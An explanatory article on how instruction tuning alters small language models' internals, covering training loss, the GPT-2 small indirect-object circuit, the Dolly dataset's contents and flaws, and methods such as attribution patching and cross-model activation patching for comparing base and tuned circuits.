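# How instruction tuning changes the internal mechanisms of small language models

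## What is instruction tuning, and what is there inside a model for it to change?

Instruction tuning is a stage in training a language model. Developers first train a *base model* on enormous amounts of general text, solely to predict how the text continues. Instruction tuning then trains that model on a far smaller collection of instructions, each paired with a good answer, so that it responds to a request instead of extending it. The collection covers many kinds of task. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the goal as following instructions in general, including instructions for tasks outside the collection.

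The publicly released tuned version, the *instruct model*, normally has the same layers and components as its base model, so researchers can compare the two directly. This comparison is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. Tuning may keep the components the base model uses for a task and change how strongly each one contributes (*reweighting*), or the tuned model may use a largely different set of components to perform the same task (*rewiring*).

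### From continuing a text to answering it

A base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as in an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Lists of questions are common in written text, so this is a reasonable guess at what comes next. An instruct model replies that the capital is Paris. Jurafsky and Martin give a similar failure from early work with OpenAI's GPT models, in which the model responded to the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" with "The small dog crossed the road."

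Such a failure need not mean that the base model lacks the knowledge. When OpenAI released InstructGPT, its tuned version of the large model GPT-3, it described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to bring out with prompts alone. The reason OpenAI gives in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) is that the whole procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, too little to teach the model much that was new. OpenAI inferred this from the amount of training without looking inside the model, where even a short training run could reroute a computation.

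Instruction tuning can change a small model's behaviour quickly. Lambert's book includes an exercise that tunes OLMo-2 1B, an open base model with about 1 billion parameters, on human-written instructions and answers. Before training, the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and then stops.

### The training loss

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For an instruction $I$ and an answer of $n$ tokens $C_1, \dots, C_n$, the quantity that instruction tuning minimises is the negative log-probability of the answer given the instruction, which Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, write as

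$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(C_j \mid I, C_1, \dots, C_{j-1})$$

Suppose the instruction is the question about France and the answer has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and an end marker. The base model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10 (the numbers are invented). Using natural logarithms, the loss is 1.61 + 0.69 + 2.30, or 4.6. Training shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the three probabilities rise to 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.05, or 0.38. Most of the improvement here comes from the end marker, because the base model was more likely to continue with another question than to stop.

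Instruction tuning uses the same formula as pre-training on general text, but the data and a few settings differ. Developers write each pair into a *chat template*, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. They usually leave the instruction's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and not user questions. They also use a lower learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. For the OLMo 2 models, the peak learning rate was $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pre-training and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in instruction tuning, according to Lambert.

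Leaving the instruction out of the scoring is a convention, and it can make the tuned model worse. Shi and colleagues scored the instruction's tokens as well, mainly on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They tested the tuned models on AlpacaEval 1.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Scoring the instruction raised the win rate from 4.4% to 9.8% after tuning on one dataset of long instructions and short answers, but barely changed it (33.1% to 32.9%) after tuning on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting on the answers.

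The invented drop from 4.6 to 0.38 is also larger than usual. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) compares the probabilities that base and tuned models give to the same training examples. After tuning with the conventional loss, the answers' probabilities changed little for all but one of the base models, while the instructions became less probable. So the base models already assigned fairly high probability to good answers when given the instruction. This fits OpenAI's "unlocking" account, though an average over whole answers can hide a large change at a few decisive tokens, such as the first word or the end marker.

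### Where instruction tuning stands among the stages of training

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for what follows pre-training. They first tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by people. They then used *preference tuning*, which teaches a model which of several answers is better. People ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. They then used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Human judges preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. This is good evidence for the sequence as a whole, but it does not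 show how much instruction tuning contributed.

Later recipes are larger and add stages. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, uses roughly a million instruction examples, whereas Databricks' Dolly, a well-known early instruction dataset, has about 15,000. Tülu 3 also uses roughly a million preference pairs, and it ends with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics. According to Lambert, instruction tuning supplies the question-and-answer format and the basic ability to follow instructions, while preference tuning mostly shapes style.

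Comparing the internals of a base model with those of its released instruct version shows the combined effect of every training stage between them. To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, a researcher needs either a checkpoint saved immediately after that stage or their own tuning run.

### One prompt through a transformer

Almost all current language models are *transformers*. Their *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in February 2019, has 124 million parameters (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how this model processes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary".

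The model's tokeniser splits the prompt into fourteen tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. The model looks up a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) for each token and adds a second vector for the token's position. This sum is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running total of activations at each position. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its output to it.

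GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each of them makes two additions. The first comes from twelve *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. One set of weights in a head determines how strongly the current position draws on each earlier position. Another set determines what the head copies from there. The second addition comes from a *feed-forward layer*, which works on each position separately: it expands the vector to four times its width, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result again. If $x$ stands for the residual stream, $h_j$ for the heads and $m$ for the feed-forward layer, and with some rescaling steps left out, a layer computes

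$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_{j} h_j(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + m(x)$$

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last position, here the word "to", into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by their sum gives the probabilities used in the training loss. The model outputs one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

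Instruction tuning changes a model's weights but not its architecture. The InstructGPT models, for instance, have the same architecture as GPT-3. Any new mechanism must therefore come from existing components doing a different job or responding to one another differently, not from extra heads or layers. Many such changes are possible because all components share one residual stream, so any later component can in principle use what an earlier one wrote.

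### A circuit in GPT-2 small

A *circuit* is the set of components and connections that produces one behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit that produces the answer "Mary" in a task they call indirect object identification. They built test sentences from 15 templates and measured the *logit difference*, the score of the correct name minus the score of the repeated one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and scored the correct name higher in 99.3% of cases.

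One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads together carry out roughly this procedure, and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record which word came just before |
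| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Produce a similar signal by using the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the final "to", use the signal to steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
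| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

The results in this table come mainly from *patching*, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. Wang and colleagues paired each sentence with a copy that had three unrelated names in place of "Mary", "John" and "John". They ran the model on both sentences and stored the activations, then reran the original with one head's output taken from the copy. They held the other heads at their original values so that the change could reach only the final scores. If the logit difference falls sharply, that head was supplying information about the names directly to the output. This test identified three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers, called the name movers. The researchers then used the same procedure to find which heads influence where the name movers attend,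 working back from the output towards the input.

Patching can also show *what* a head passes on. The S-inhibition heads might transmit the identity of the repeated name or its position in the sentence. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues swapped only the first two names, so that the sentence began "When John and Mary", and inserted these heads' outputs from that sentence into the model's run on the original. The swapped sentence still repeats "John", but the first "John" is where "Mary" is in the original. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had a higher logit than "Mary". When they kept the positions and changed the names at random, the difference fell only to 2.45, which shows that the heads mainly transmit position.

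*Ablation* removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. The simplest method is to set the component's output to zero, but later components may rely on the usual level of that output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way. They instead replaced the output with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. The average keeps information that all those sentences share, such as the presence of a name, but removes information about which name it is. Ablating all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, although the researchers had expected it to break the behaviour. The eight backup heads had taken over. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that this happens because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Because other components can compensate, a small effect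 from an ablation is only weak evidence that a component was idle.

When the researchers ablated every head outside the circuit, the remaining 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. The account also predicts errors. If the model relies on detecting repetition, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should confuse it, and in such texts GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. In a harder test, the researchers searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some groups, the gap was nearly as large as the original logit difference, so the account is missing parts of the mechanism. It also leaves the feed-forward layers unexplained, although the model cannot do the task without the ones after the first.

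### What counts as small, and why researchers choose it

Researchers don't agree on how large a small language model can be. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) cites a survey of models from 100 million to 5 billion parameters, and sets its own limit for "tiny" models at 3 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) counts most models under 10 billion as small because they fit on a consumer device. Here, *small* means up to about 4 billion parameters, which includes GPT-2 small and current models for phones and laptops. *Less Is More* (2026) lists several of these current models: Google's Gemma models of 1 to 4 billion, Alibaba's Qwen3 from 0.6 billion, and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at 3.8 billion. Some comparisons of base and tuned models exist only at 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it is an assumption that those results hold for smaller models.

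Small models are practical to study because patching requires a fresh run for each component and each sentence, and 144 heads over several hundred sentences is manageable on modest hardware. What researchers learn from them may also apply to other models. Wang and colleagues compare their work to the use of model organisms in biology, where close study of one species reveals things that hold for others. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) points out that researchers first described circuits and induction heads in transformers of only 1 to 10 million parameters. But the same paper reads earlier work on such models as a sign that they may behave as a different kind of system rather than as smaller copies of large ones. Wang and colleagues met a mild version of this problem when they took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, which has 355 million parameters.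 They again found a small set of heads that directly drove the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names.

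## What does an instruction-tuning dataset such as Dolly contain?

Dolly, short for databricks-dolly-15k, is one of the best-known instruction-tuning datasets. The software company Databricks published it in April 2023. It contains about 15,000 records, all written by people. Its contents matter when studying a tuned model's internals because the training loss rewards only the behaviour in the examples. If the way a model does arithmetic changes after training on a dataset with almost no arithmetic, the change is a side effect.

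### Who wrote Dolly, and why

Databricks made the Dolly dataset to replace one with legal restrictions. Its first Dolly model, released in March 2023, was trained on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that Stanford researchers had generated with an OpenAI model. OpenAI's terms are meant to prevent anyone from using its models' output to build a competitor. According to Databricks' *Free Dolly* (2023), the most common question about the first model was whether people could use it commercially, and the answer was "probably not".

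More than 5,000 Databricks employees wrote the new records in March and April 2023. Databricks asked them for pairs of prompts and responses in eight categories, seven of which came from the InstructGPT paper. It told them not to use generative AI or take information from the web, except from Wikipedia for certain categories. From halfway through, contributors could also rephrase and answer questions that their colleagues had written.

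The company kept the guidelines short so that more people would finish the task, and it warns users that contributors may not have followed them strictly. The licence, Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 3.0, allows commercial use. Anyone who distributes an adapted version must credit the source and keep the same licence.

### The records

Each record in Dolly has four text fields, named *instruction*, *context*, *response* and *category*. The context is a reference passage, usually from Wikipedia, and is empty in most records. Some passages contain Wikipedia's bracketed citation numbers, which Databricks recommends removing before training.

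The table gives the number of records in each category in the current file, which has 15,011.

| Category | Records | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Open QA | 3,742 | Why can camels go without water for so long? |
| General QA | 2,191 | Should investors try to time the market? |
| Classification | 2,136 | Sort these animals into mammals, reptiles and birds |
| Closed QA | 1,773 | When was this person born, according to the passage? |
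| Brainstorming | 1,766 | Suggest uses for old books |
| Information extraction | 1,506 | List the countries named in the passage |
| Summarisation | 1,188 | Summarise this passage about St Paul's Cathedral |
| Creative writing | 709 | Write an adventure story about a cat |

Open QA and general QA, which the writer answers from general knowledge, make up about 40% of the records. The categories that normally come with a passage (closed QA, information extraction and summarisation) make up another 30%. Creative writing makes up less than 5%.

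The division between short questions and questions about a passage also appears in the prompt lengths. In *CASTILLO*, Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025) sampled 2,000 Dolly prompts and counted their tokens with the Llama 3.2 1B tokeniser. The median prompt had 50 tokens, but the mean was 126, and the longest 1% had more than about 795. These counts probably include a fixed block of template text, because no prompt had fewer than 36 tokens and another dataset in the study had the same minimum. The typical request is therefore a single short sentence. The answers average about 91 tokens, according to *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Yizhong Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of instruction datasets.

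The category labels are not always reliable. The brainstorming category includes a question about which years the Australian women's cricket team won the World Cup, which has a single correct answer, and the creative writing category includes "How to sell?" Researchers who use the labels to compare tasks should check them first. The dataset also contains fewer than 15,000 different kinds of request, because some of its 15,000 records are near-repeats. For example, several are questions about whether obscure musical instruments are string or percussion, with only the names changed.

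### Why copies differ by a few records

Published record counts for the dataset differ. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) gives 15,011, TensorFlow's catalogue gives 15,014, and a copy used in a tutorial by Argilla, a maker of data-labelling software, has 15,015.

A clean-up explains most of the discrepancy. In *Fix lines with duplicated response*, the Databricks developer srowen proposed deleting three records whose response merely repeated the instruction, which reduces the total from 15,014 to 15,011. The same change removed the context from 128 records where it was a copy of the response, and relabelled them as open QA. With the context left in, a model would only have had to copy the answer from the prompt.

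The extra record in the 15,015 copy remains unexplained. Databricks' *Commit History* shows that developers deleted the file, restored the original and reversed two other uploads before they added "recent fixes", but none of the commit descriptions mentions a missing record. One record in 15,000 will not noticeably affect training. The clean-up matters more, because two experiments that both used Dolly may have had different contexts and labels for more than a hundred records.

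### From a record to a training example

A training program turns each record into one continuous text. One very short record in the copy of Dolly from Argilla's *Curate an instruction dataset for supervised fine-tuning* has the instruction "Which is a species of fish? Tope or Rope", an empty context, the response "Tope" (a small shark), and the category "classification".

Databricks' template for its own models puts fixed wording around these fields. The table shows the resulting text in order and which tokens count towards the training loss.

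| Part of the text | Content | Scored? |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A fixed statement that an instruction follows and needs a suitable response | No |
| Instruction marker | A fixed heading | No |
| Instruction | Which is a species of fish? Tope or Rope | No |
| Response marker | A fixed heading that opens the answer | No |
| Response | Tope | Yes |
| End marker | A fixed sign that the answer is complete | Yes |

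If the record had a context, the template would add it under its own heading between the instruction and the response. The template leaves out the category, so the model has to infer from the wording that this is a classification task. The model still processes the unscored parts, and attention heads can carry information from them to the response tokens.

The number of records in a category is also a poor measure of its influence on training. Training programs commonly average the loss over all the scored tokens in a batch, so longer answers have more influence. The answer "Tope" and the end marker are two or three tokens together, while a 300-token story has about a hundred times as many. Creative writing, with 709 records, therefore contributes more to the training signal than its share of the records, and one-word classifications contribute less. In the shortest answers, the end marker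 is a large share of the tokens the model learns to predict.

### Errors in the records

Some of Dolly's answers are wrong. *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset* (He, Garg and Mueller) used a language model to estimate how trustworthy each response in the dataset is. One of the lowest-scoring records gives Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil. Another asks which of several notable people named Liebers was born first, and the response names a man born in 1960 although the passage lists someone born in 1958. A third sorts animals into mammals and reptiles, and includes a "snack" among the reptiles.

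Errors in how a record is structured may do more damage than wrong facts. One instruction asks whether "these states" are in Eastern Time, Central Time or neither, but the list of states is in the response field, apparently because the text was split in the wrong place. Training on this record therefore teaches the model to continue the user's question, as a base model would, when instruction tuning is meant to teach it to answer.

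He and colleagues do not give an error rate, and records selected for their low scores cannot be used to estimate one. The checker is a commercial product of Cleanlab, which published the article, and it also makes mistakes. It flagged a response saying that the world celebrates Hindi on 10 January, and the article gives 14 September as the correct date. India marks its national Hindi Day on 14 September, but World Hindi Day is 10 January, so the employee's answer was defensible.

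People have also corrected the dataset by hand. In a project organised by Argilla, reviewers could rewrite the instruction, context or response of each record. They judged that a considerable share of the records they submitted needed a change, most often to the response. The guidelines also asked for clear and concise wording, so a reviewer might rewrite a correct answer for its style, and this share is therefore not an error rate.

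Other answers were correct in 2023 but have since become outdated or will. For example, a list of the last ten baseball World Series champions ends with 2022. A small model trained on such records does not necessarily learn every wrong or outdated statement in them, because each appears among thousands of others and the correct fact often appeared many times in the pre-training data.

### What Dolly leaves out

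Dolly covers fewer kinds of request than people make of current assistants. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the ten classes into which the InstructGPT researchers sorted instructions. Dolly has no category for two of them, chat and rewriting a given text. The survey's own, broader scheme adds classes such as mathematics, code, translation and role-playing, which Dolly also lacks.

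Each Dolly record holds one instruction and one response, so the format has no place for a user's follow-up question. The comparison by Yizhong Wang and colleagues gives Dolly an average of 1.0 exchanges per record. The format also has no field for a *system prompt*, the text that a developer places before a conversation to set the model's role or rules. A contributor could have written a conversation or a system prompt into the instruction field, but the template would not have marked it as either.

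A response in Dolly can be a refusal, but none of the eight categories requires one, so a model trained only on Dolly gets little practice in recognising harmful requests. The dataset also contains some rude text. For example, software used by He et al. flagged a comic letter that addresses a housemate as "Dear Drooling Moron".

Code and mathematics are rare in the dataset. Some records concern computing, such as one that asks for a good sorting algorithm and has the answer "Quicksort", but naming an algorithm is much easier than writing the program. Databricks' *Dolly*, the documentation for the models trained on this data, lists programming problems and mathematical operations among the largest model's weaknesses. These weaknesses are consistent with the gaps in the data, but the base model might already have had them.

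The text is in American English, with rare exceptions such as a Dutch passage about Good Friday. The topics also reflect the fact that Databricks employees wrote the records. For example, one record contains a request for five data-themed cocktails and a response that includes a "Datatini". Databricks cautions that its employees' interests and word choices are not representative of people in general.

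### Other ways to build an instruction dataset

Asking thousands of employees to write examples is unusual. For FLAN, an earlier and cheaper project, Google researchers reused 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*). They wrote ten templates for each dataset to turn its examples into instructions. A film review with the label "positive" might become a request to judge the reviewer's opinion, with "positive" as the answer.

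This method produces many examples with answers that someone has already checked, but the answers are short and the requests resemble academic tests. In the sample of FLAN's larger successor that Yizhong Wang and colleagues examined, answers averaged 31 tokens, about a third of Dolly's average. Super-Natural Instructions, another collection of this type, covers 1,616 tasks with expert-written instructions, according to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026).

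Self-Instruct, by Yizhong Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), uses a language model to write the data. The researchers began with 175 tasks written by people. They showed GPT-3 a few at a time and asked for new ones. They discarded those too similar to existing instructions and added the rest to the pool they drew examples from. GPT-3 then wrote the inputs and answers, producing about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 input and answer pairs. The researchers checked a sample of 200 instructions, with one input and answer for each. They found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Dolly's errors look less serious by comparison, although there is no comparable audit of Dolly.

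Alpaca uses a simplified version of this procedure with a stronger OpenAI model, and has about 52,000 records. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues found that the median prompt is 49 tokens in Alpaca and 50 in Dolly, but the longest 1% of prompts start at 114 tokens in Alpaca and about 795 in Dolly. Alpaca therefore gives a model far less practice in answering from a long passage.

Recent small models learn from much larger mixtures that combine these methods. *SmolLM2* (Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes SmolTalk, a mixture of around a million examples. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used it to tune its 1.7-billion-parameter model, also called SmolLM2. The largest part is about 400,000 multi-turn conversations generated with Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Smaller parts train the model to summarise, rewrite text in a different tone, and obey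 constraints such as a fixed number of sentences. Hugging Face also added existing datasets for mathematics, code and system prompts.

SmolTalk thus contains most of what Dolly lacks, which makes it harder to interpret differences in a model's internals before and after tuning. For example, if the circuit for addition differs between SmolLM2's base and instruct versions, the cause could be learning to follow instructions in general or training on the many math problems in SmolTalk. The second explanation is much less likely for a model trained on Dolly.

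### The Dolly models, and how researchers use the data now

Databricks trained three models on the dataset, under the name Dolly 2.0. It built dolly-v2-12b, dolly-v2-7b and dolly-v2-3b from Pythia base models with 12, 6.9 and 2.8 billion parameters, released by the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Only dolly-v2-3b is under the limit of about 4 billion parameters for a small model.

The Dolly models are no longer competitive as assistants, and Databricks did not present even the largest as state of the art when it was new. They are still useful for studying instruction tuning because Databricks tuned them only on the Dolly dataset, without preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Any difference between Pythia 2.8B and dolly-v2-3b therefore comes from instruction tuning alone. The weights, tuning data and training code for this pair are also openly available. Instruction tuning can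 also make a model worse at some tasks. Databricks reports that the larger dolly-v2-12b lost some abilities that its base model had, including writing well-formatted letters, but its documentation includes no test of whether the ability was gone or only harder to elicit.

Researchers continue to train models on the dataset, partly because its labels make it easy to divide by task. In *Towards Building the Federated GPT*, Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues (2023) split it among ten simulated users, some of whom had no examples from certain categories. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model by combining updates from these users without pooling their records. GPT-4 judged this model's answers to be better than those of models tuned on a single user's share. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the greater variety of instructions, but the combined training also used far more records,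 so the comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

Researchers in 2026 also use Dolly as a source of test questions. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026), a study of ways to shorten prompts, takes 664 prompts from Dolly, more than from any other source, and relies on its human-written labels to compare categories. Mislabelled records such as the cricket question would make that comparison less reliable. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) handles a similar problem more carefully. It uses Dolly's general QA and brainstorming questions as examples of clear questions with many acceptable answers, and includes a manual check of whether each question allowed more than a fixed set of answers.

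## How can the circuits of a base model and its tuned version be compared?

To compare circuits, researchers need prompts that are much more tightly controlled than Dolly's. They choose a task in which the next token shows which of two answers the model favours, then find the components that influence this choice in each model and compare the two sets. They can also insert one model's activations into the other. These methods compare the models' components and the connections between them. Crosscoders instead compare the information that passes through those components and connections, using a single set of concept-like directions learned for both models.

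Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared base and instruct models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts that contradict what the models learned in pre-training. One prompt states that Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball, then repeats the sentence and stops just before the sport. A model continues with "basketball" if it follows the prompt and "soccer" if it relies on memory. They measured this by subtracting the logit for "soccer" from the logit for "basketball".

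Each prompt has an altered copy in which the first sentence gives the true sport. The researchers kept only facts for which both answers are single tokens, so the original and the copy have the same length and their positions correspond one to one.

### Scoring the attention heads

Patching every head in turn is slow, and a gradient is much cheaper. One backward pass through the model gives, for all the heads at once, the rate at which the logit difference $D$ changes as each head's output changes. If $z_h$ is the output of head $h$ on the original prompt and $z'_h$ its output on the altered copy, the estimated effect of patching the head is

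$$\text{score}(h) = (z'_h - z_h)^\top \frac{\partial D}{\partial z_h}$$

Suppose a head's output has only two numbers (real heads have far more). It is (1, 0) on the original prompt and (0, 1) on the copy, and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2). The output changes by (−1, 1), so the score is −1 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.2), or −0.6. Patching this head should therefore lower the model's preference for "basketball" by about 0.6, which means the head normally supports the answer in the prompt. A positive score would mean it supports the answer from memory.

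Pandere and colleagues use a score of this type, which they call logit-derivative saliency, and rank heads by its absolute size so that both kinds reach the top of the list. Using the probability of the correct answer instead of a logit difference can hide components that make that answer less likely, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

### Scoring the connections

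Two models could use the same heads but connect them differently. To detect this, researchers also score *edges*, the connections through which one component's output reaches another's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and the models that Pandere and colleagues studied have between 87,000 and 390,000, so testing each one separately takes a lot of compute.

Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, improved it by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, a technique known as integrated gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

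$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}$$

- $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the original and the altered prompt, so their difference is what patching would change.
- $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of the two prompts. The expression in the inner brackets is a blend that moves from the altered prompt towards the original as $k$ increases.
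- $m$ is the number of blends. Hanna and colleagues use five, which contain 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the original.
- $L$ is the loss, here the logit difference with its sign reversed, and $\text{in}_v$ is the receiver's input. The derivative gives the effect on the loss of a small change in that input.

The averaging corrects for gradients that are zero at the original prompt. For example, the logit difference might rise from 0 to 3 as an edge's activation goes from 0 to 0.5, then stay at 3 until the activation reaches 1. If the activation is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, patching would lower the logit difference by 3. But the gradient at 1 is zero, so the simpler method would score this edge as irrelevant. If the activation changes evenly between the two prompts, the five blends have gradients of 6, 6, 0, 0 and 0. Averaging them gives an estimated drop of 2.4,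 which is much closer to the true value.

Hanna and colleagues found that this correction matters. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the simpler method's circuits reproduced none of the model's behaviour until they contained 1,000 edges, because the method missed an essential connection from the input to the first feed-forward layer. The improved method still makes errors. On the "Mary and John" task, its circuits recovered about 60% of the logit difference, while circuits chosen by patching every edge recovered more than 80%.

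### Checking the scores

Researchers typically check a circuit by measuring its *faithfulness*. They run the model on the original prompts but give every edge outside the circuit its activation from the altered prompts. If the full model's logit difference is 3 on the original prompts and −1 on the altered ones, and the circuit alone reaches 2.4, its faithfulness is (2.4 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.85. Hanna and colleagues treat 0.85 as the minimum for a satisfactory circuit.

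Pandere and colleagues also checked the gradient scores of individual heads by applying path patching to the 20 heads with the strongest scores in each model. Wang and colleagues had used this restricted form of patching to trace the GPT-2 small circuit. The rankings from path patching and gradient scores agreed fairly well in all six models, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.85, although none was statistically significant on its own. Because the test covered only the heads with the strongest gradient scores, it could not reveal an important head with a weak score.

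Pandere and colleagues then ablated the five heads that most favoured the prompt's answer. Disturbing any five heads in the upper half of the model might affect the answer, so they also ablated ten random sets of five heads from that half. In the base version of Gemma 3 4B, ablating the chosen heads reduced the share of prompts where the model followed the false statement by 83 percentage points, while ablating the random sets had an average effect of about zero.

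These effects are hard to compare in percentage points between models that start from different levels. Before ablation, Gemma's base model followed the false statement on 87% of prompts, and its instruct version did so on only 37%. The same ablation removed more than 90% of this behaviour in both. The smaller drop in the instruct version, 34 points, therefore does not show that these heads matter less after tuning.

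### Counting the overlap

With a ranked list of heads for each model, the simplest comparison is to count the heads that appear near the top of both. Suppose two top-10 lists share eight heads. Each list has two heads that the other lacks, so the lists contain twelve different heads altogether. The *Jaccard overlap* is the number of shared items divided by the number of different items:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{8}{12} = 0.67$$

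Jaccard overlap is lower than the percentage of shared heads, and it changes in large steps when the lists are short. Two top-10 lists that share eight heads (80%) have a Jaccard overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. If they share seven, the overlap falls to 7/13, or 0.54. Pandere and colleagues count an overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as a sign of rewiring, so on top-10 lists one shared head can change whether the result counts as high.

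Some overlap would occur by chance. In a model with 400 heads, a random top-10 list contains each head with probability 10/400, so two random lists share 10 × 10/400, or 0.25 heads on average. Under the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, the probability of eight or more matches is about 1 in 8 trillion.

The overlap also depends on where the researcher cuts the list. The table shows this for two invented rankings of the same 400 heads.

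| Heads in each list | Shared heads | Jaccard overlap | Shared heads expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.33 | 6.25 |
| 200 | 120 | 0.43 | 100 |
| 400 | 400 | 1.00 | 400 |

A researcher could report from the same data that tuning left the circuit intact or that it replaced much of it, depending on how many of the top-ranked edges they compare. For Qwen 2.5 3B, Pandere and colleagues found an edge overlap of 0.67 for the top 10 edges, 0.39 for the top 50 and 0.35 for the top 1,000. They based their conclusions on the top 50 and published the other values. A rank correlation across all the edges avoids choosing a cut-off, but Hanna and colleagues point out that most edges hardly affect the task, so the order of irrelevant edges can dominate the result.

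Overlap above chance is weak evidence that two circuits do the same thing, because they can share components that many tasks use. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks within GPT-2 small and found a component overlap of at least about 0.25 for every pair, even when neither circuit could perform the other's task. This figure does not apply directly to top-10 lists, because larger circuits overlap more by chance.

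### Inserting one model's activations into the other

Overlap is a comparison of two separate searches. *Cross-model activation patching*, which *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced, tests the difference between the models directly. Ordinary patching runs one model on two prompts, and this method runs two models on the same prompt:

1. Run the tuned model on a prompt and store the output of one component.
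2. Run the base model on the same prompt and record its logit difference.
3. Run the base model again with the stored output in place of its own, and see how far the logit difference moves towards that of the tuned model.

If the logit difference is 1.0 in the base model, 3.0 in the tuned model and 1.8 after the patch, patching this one output closes 40% of the gap (these numbers are also invented). Researchers can then patch in the opposite direction to see whether the tuned model loses the behaviour when it receives the base model's activation. They can also replace more than one head. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps all the activations of one layer between a base model and a preference-tuned one.

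A patch can succeed even if tuning left the patched head's weights unchanged, because the head's output can also change when an earlier component sends it different information. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore uses cross-model activation patching only to find where the effect of an instruction appears during a run, and uses another method to find the source of that effect.

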